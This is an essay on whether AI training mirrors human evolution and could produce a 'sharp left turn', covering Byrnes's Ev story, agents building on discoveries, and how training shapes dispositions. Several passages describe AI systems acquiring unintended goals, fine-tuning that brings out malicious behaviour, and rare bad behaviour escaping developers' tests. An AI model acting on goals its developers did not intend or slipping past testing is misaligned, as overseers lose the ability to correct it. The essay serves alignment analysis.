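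According to Pope, AI development has no such reserve of wasted learning. Developers spend most of their computing power training one large model rather than breeding millions of small ones and discarding what each has learned. To repeat the human jump, they would have to build a learner whose objective left out human values, let it learn billions of times more than the process that designed it did, and never intervene.

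This is a strong objection to the argument that AI will make a sudden leap because humans did. It also undermines the idea that a small change in brain design explains the breadth of human achievement. But AI could still advance quickly if, as Pope notes, AI systems do AI research or gather and refine their own training data. He expects current alignment methods to keep working after most research advances, and suggests testing this by pairing each method with each advance, which would give 88 pairs for the eight methods and eleven advances he lists. He considers it riskier for AI systems to refine their own data, because models get their values more from data than from network design.

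He has a separate objection about motives. A person born today grows up in different surroundings from an ancient forager on the savannah, so in AI terms the two are separate training runs of the same design. Their different behaviour therefore does not show what one trained system does when its circumstances change, as a grown forager's move to a city would.

This is right about whole lifetimes, but new options can also change behaviour within a single life. Someone who first tastes ice cream at forty can enjoy it immediately. An innate drive can respond at once to something that was absent during its evolution, and a trained disposition might do the same with something absent from its training.

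### The story of Ev

Byrnes agrees with much of this criticism, but tells a story in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* that keeps part of the worry without comparing training to evolution. In it, a demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago. She wants each person to pass on as many genes as possible, given how everyone else behaves. She gives them a powerful ability to learn, along with drives such as an aversion to injury and a taste for sweet food. She tests groups of them in Africa, adjusts the design until they do well, and leaves.

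When she returns in 2025, she finds people eating ice cream, exploring imaginary landscapes in video games and planning their lives around the position of Jupiter. Some take drugs to suppress their hunger, and others use hormonal birth control. People still have the drives she gave them, but they have invented options she never tested.

In this story, Ev stands for AI developers, human learning for training, and Ev's absence for a period in which AI systems work things out without close supervision. The creatures themselves cause the important change in circumstances. A designer who tests a system with the options available today may not learn what it will do with options it invents later.

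Jacob Cannell takes a more favourable view of the human outcome. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* measures success by the number of gene copies and estimates that humans have been more than 10,000 times as successful as a typical great ape species. If Ev wanted a large population, she should be delighted. Byrnes answers that Ev is fictional, so readers can give her any goal they like, but she would still be surprised, and some surprises could be unwelcome.

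Cannell's count shows that a designer can get a good result without instilling the intended goal. It gives less reason to expect the result to last, because people increased their numbers through farming and medicine for their own reasons, and most countries now have too few births to replace their populations.

The story's main weakness as a forecast is that Ev went away, whereas developers can watch, inspect and change their systems. Byrnes accepts that this is a big difference, but expects supervision to become harder once AI systems make discoveries faster than people can follow.

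### Can AI systems build on their own discoveries?

The worry about Ev applies mainly to systems that can keep extending their own knowledge. Byrnes wrote in January 2025 that public models could not generate ideas, select the good ones and build on them to any significant degree. Later systems have done all three, at least when people provided a suitable environment.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing the Collective Intelligence of AI Agents in the Wild*, describe a public website where AI agents post solutions to open mathematical problems and discuss them. Within about two months of its launch, agents had set 11 records. One was for the number of balls that can touch a central ball of the same size without overlapping. The maximum is 12 in three dimensions, and the best known arrangement in eleven dimensions had 593.

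One agent posted an arrangement of 594 balls that almost worked. Another found a better way to reduce the remaining overlaps, noticed that many of the numbers describing the arrangement were close to whole numbers, and rounded them to get an exact solution. The researchers then had agents extend the method, which eventually produced an arrangement of 604. The agents built on each other's work, but people had chosen the problems, and a program checked which solutions were valid.

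*Epi* (2026) reports 120 record-setting results from a research agent that keeps its memory between sessions, again on problems with checkable answers. Building on discoveries is harder when no program can identify the good ones. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave teams of agents the research questions from three recent papers about AI and the equipment to study them, but withheld the findings. The agents had no internet access, no score to aim for and no human help during the work. They chose their own directions, published papers for each other and periodically reconsidered their plans.

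The teams recovered 62.7% of the withheld findings on average, compared with about 14% to 21% for other AI research systems. Some findings might have been in the models' training data, but the other systems used many of the same models, so memory alone doesn't explain the difference. The agents did worst at finding deeper explanations that built on earlier discoveries, and they spent much of their time on questions that human researchers considered unpromising.

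Agents also lose knowledge when they pass it on. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, had six models play 56 small games with hidden rules. In one condition, a single agent played eight rounds and remembered everything. In another, a chain of eight agents played one round each, and each left a note of at most 300 characters for the next. By the end, the chains had reached only the level a single agent reached after two and a half to four rounds.

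On the games where their chains lost most, the two strongest models recovered 70% and 82% of the loss when each writer could consult the record of every earlier round. The notes were no longer than before, so their length was not the main problem for these models. Agents can easily lose a rule that takes several rounds to work out if each sees only one round and a summary of the rest. In an earlier experiment, chains of people did about as well as individuals, but those people could pass on a route through a game, whereas Liu changed the layout every time.

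Shared records may help with this. In *SciMARS*, Wu and Liu (2026) gave a team of agents a shared memory and a way to revise its own procedures, and the number of scientific problems the team solved in 18 attempts rose from 8 to 12. This is encouraging, but the difference could easily be chance.

Byrnes's claim is therefore out of date for systems that combine public models with shared records and a reliable way to check results. It is still partly right about work that depends on judgement. Most of the new knowledge also stays outside the models. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, published in October 2026, describes models as "largely static" after release.

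Byrnes thinks real understanding has to be in a network's parameters. In the discussion of *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn*, he imagines training a model on text with all traces of linear algebra removed, then giving it textbooks on the subject to consult. He predicts that the model could not go beyond them. Each idea in the books depends on several others, and the model has only a fixed number of processing steps before it must produce its next word. A student would spend weeks on the same books, and her brain would change as she read.

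Others reply that a model can write explanations for itself and use them in later steps. Nobody has run the experiment, and the mathematical proofs of 2026 do not settle the matter because the models that helped find them had already trained on a lot of mathematics. Byrnes still described the human learning algorithm as different from language models and more powerful in *My AGI safety research* on 4 December 2026.

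### Differences in what they learn from

Pre-training gives a network the products of thousands of years of culture, including written knowledge that no newborn inherits. Networks therefore already have much of what caused the human jump in ability, which makes a similar jump less likely. This head start also makes their broad competence weaker evidence that their abilities carry over to unfamiliar tasks.

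For dispositions, the same difference is mostly encouraging. One reader of *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* pointed out that models learn from personal anecdotes, court judgments and books of philosophy, which describe what people value in far more detail than Ev's simple drives could. But this text also describes malice, and fine-tuning on flawed code can bring out malicious behavior in a model.

Networks also train on a huge variety of tasks at once, while most transfer studies train people on one. Years of schooling are a fairer human comparison, so the near-zero transfer from chess lessons and memory courses gives little reason to expect networks' abilities to be narrow. Variety might help good dispositions spread as well as abilities, so this difference does not clearly favour either side of the argument about alignment.

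### Differences in structure and correction

In people, hunger and thirst depend partly on circuits deep in the brain that learning algebra doesn't change. A language model normally has no separate set of drives, and the training that improves its skills adjusts the same parameters that produce its dispositions. Its skills can still depend on partly separate groups of those parameters, but training may also change its dispositions.

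The human separation between abilities and motives may therefore not carry over to AI. A network's good dispositions may be easier to damage by accident than a human motive such as thirst. For example, training on bad medical advice led to harmful answers on other subjects. Good dispositions may also be easier to improve on purpose in a network, because developers can adjust them directly.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that training is more like selective breeding than natural selection, because breeders can look ahead and natural selection could not. A breeder who wants gentle dogs can choose gentle parents and stop using a line that turns out to bite. Developers can similarly test a model for the behaviour they want and retrain it, so the human failure to value reproductive fitness is too pessimistic an example for AI.

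Breeders and developers can select only for what they observe. Suppose a system behaves badly in one of every 10,000 situations. A developer who tests 1,000 situations at random has about a 90% chance of missing the problem. Testing more situations would help, but developers can't test situations that can arise only after the system or someone else invents something new.

Brains also have to run on little energy, fit through the birth canal and develop on a rough schedule. Developers can make a network larger, copy it or restart its training. Without a tight limit on size, a network has room for many specialised solutions, so it may not need to reuse one general method as much as a brain does. Human generality would then be weaker evidence for a general core in AI. But copying makes it easier to accumulate knowledge. Liu found that a fresh agent with the full record of earlier rounds did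 about as well as the agent that had played them, and no person can give a successor such a complete record.

Limits may even help a population develop a culture. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulated world of AI agents, cumulative culture arose when environmental pressure, limits on the agents' thinking and lasting shared objects reinforced each other. Scale and intelligence alone were not enough. So removing the brain's limits won't necessarily make every human strength appear sooner in AI.

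Unlike a person, a network has no fixed childhood, so developers can correct its dispositions at any stage. But the same flexibility lets later training overwrite what the network learned earlier, a problem that Google Research and others are trying to solve.

### What holds under every mapping

Some claims about learning do not depend on whether training is more like evolution, childhood or breeding. For example, if two dispositions produce the same behaviour throughout training, the training signal cannot favour one over the other. A parent who rewards a child for tidying cannot tell from the tidy room whether the child likes order or only the reward. The same limit applied when natural selection produced the taste for sweetness and when the models were fine-tuned on cheese preferences. Something else about the learner, such as its innate drives or earlier training, determines which disposition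 it acquires.

The difference may become visible only when the options change, and a learner changes its own options by making discoveries. People did this over many generations, and AI agents that build on each other's results can do it on a smaller scale. As a system discovers more, its past behaviour becomes less useful for predicting what it will choose next.

Yudkowsky's point that reality corrects false beliefs but not unwanted goals also holds under every mapping. The standard for goals has to come from something else, such as an innate drive, a parent or a developer. Developers can keep supplying it after training, which Ev did not, but only if they notice when a system's new options make the old standard inadequate.
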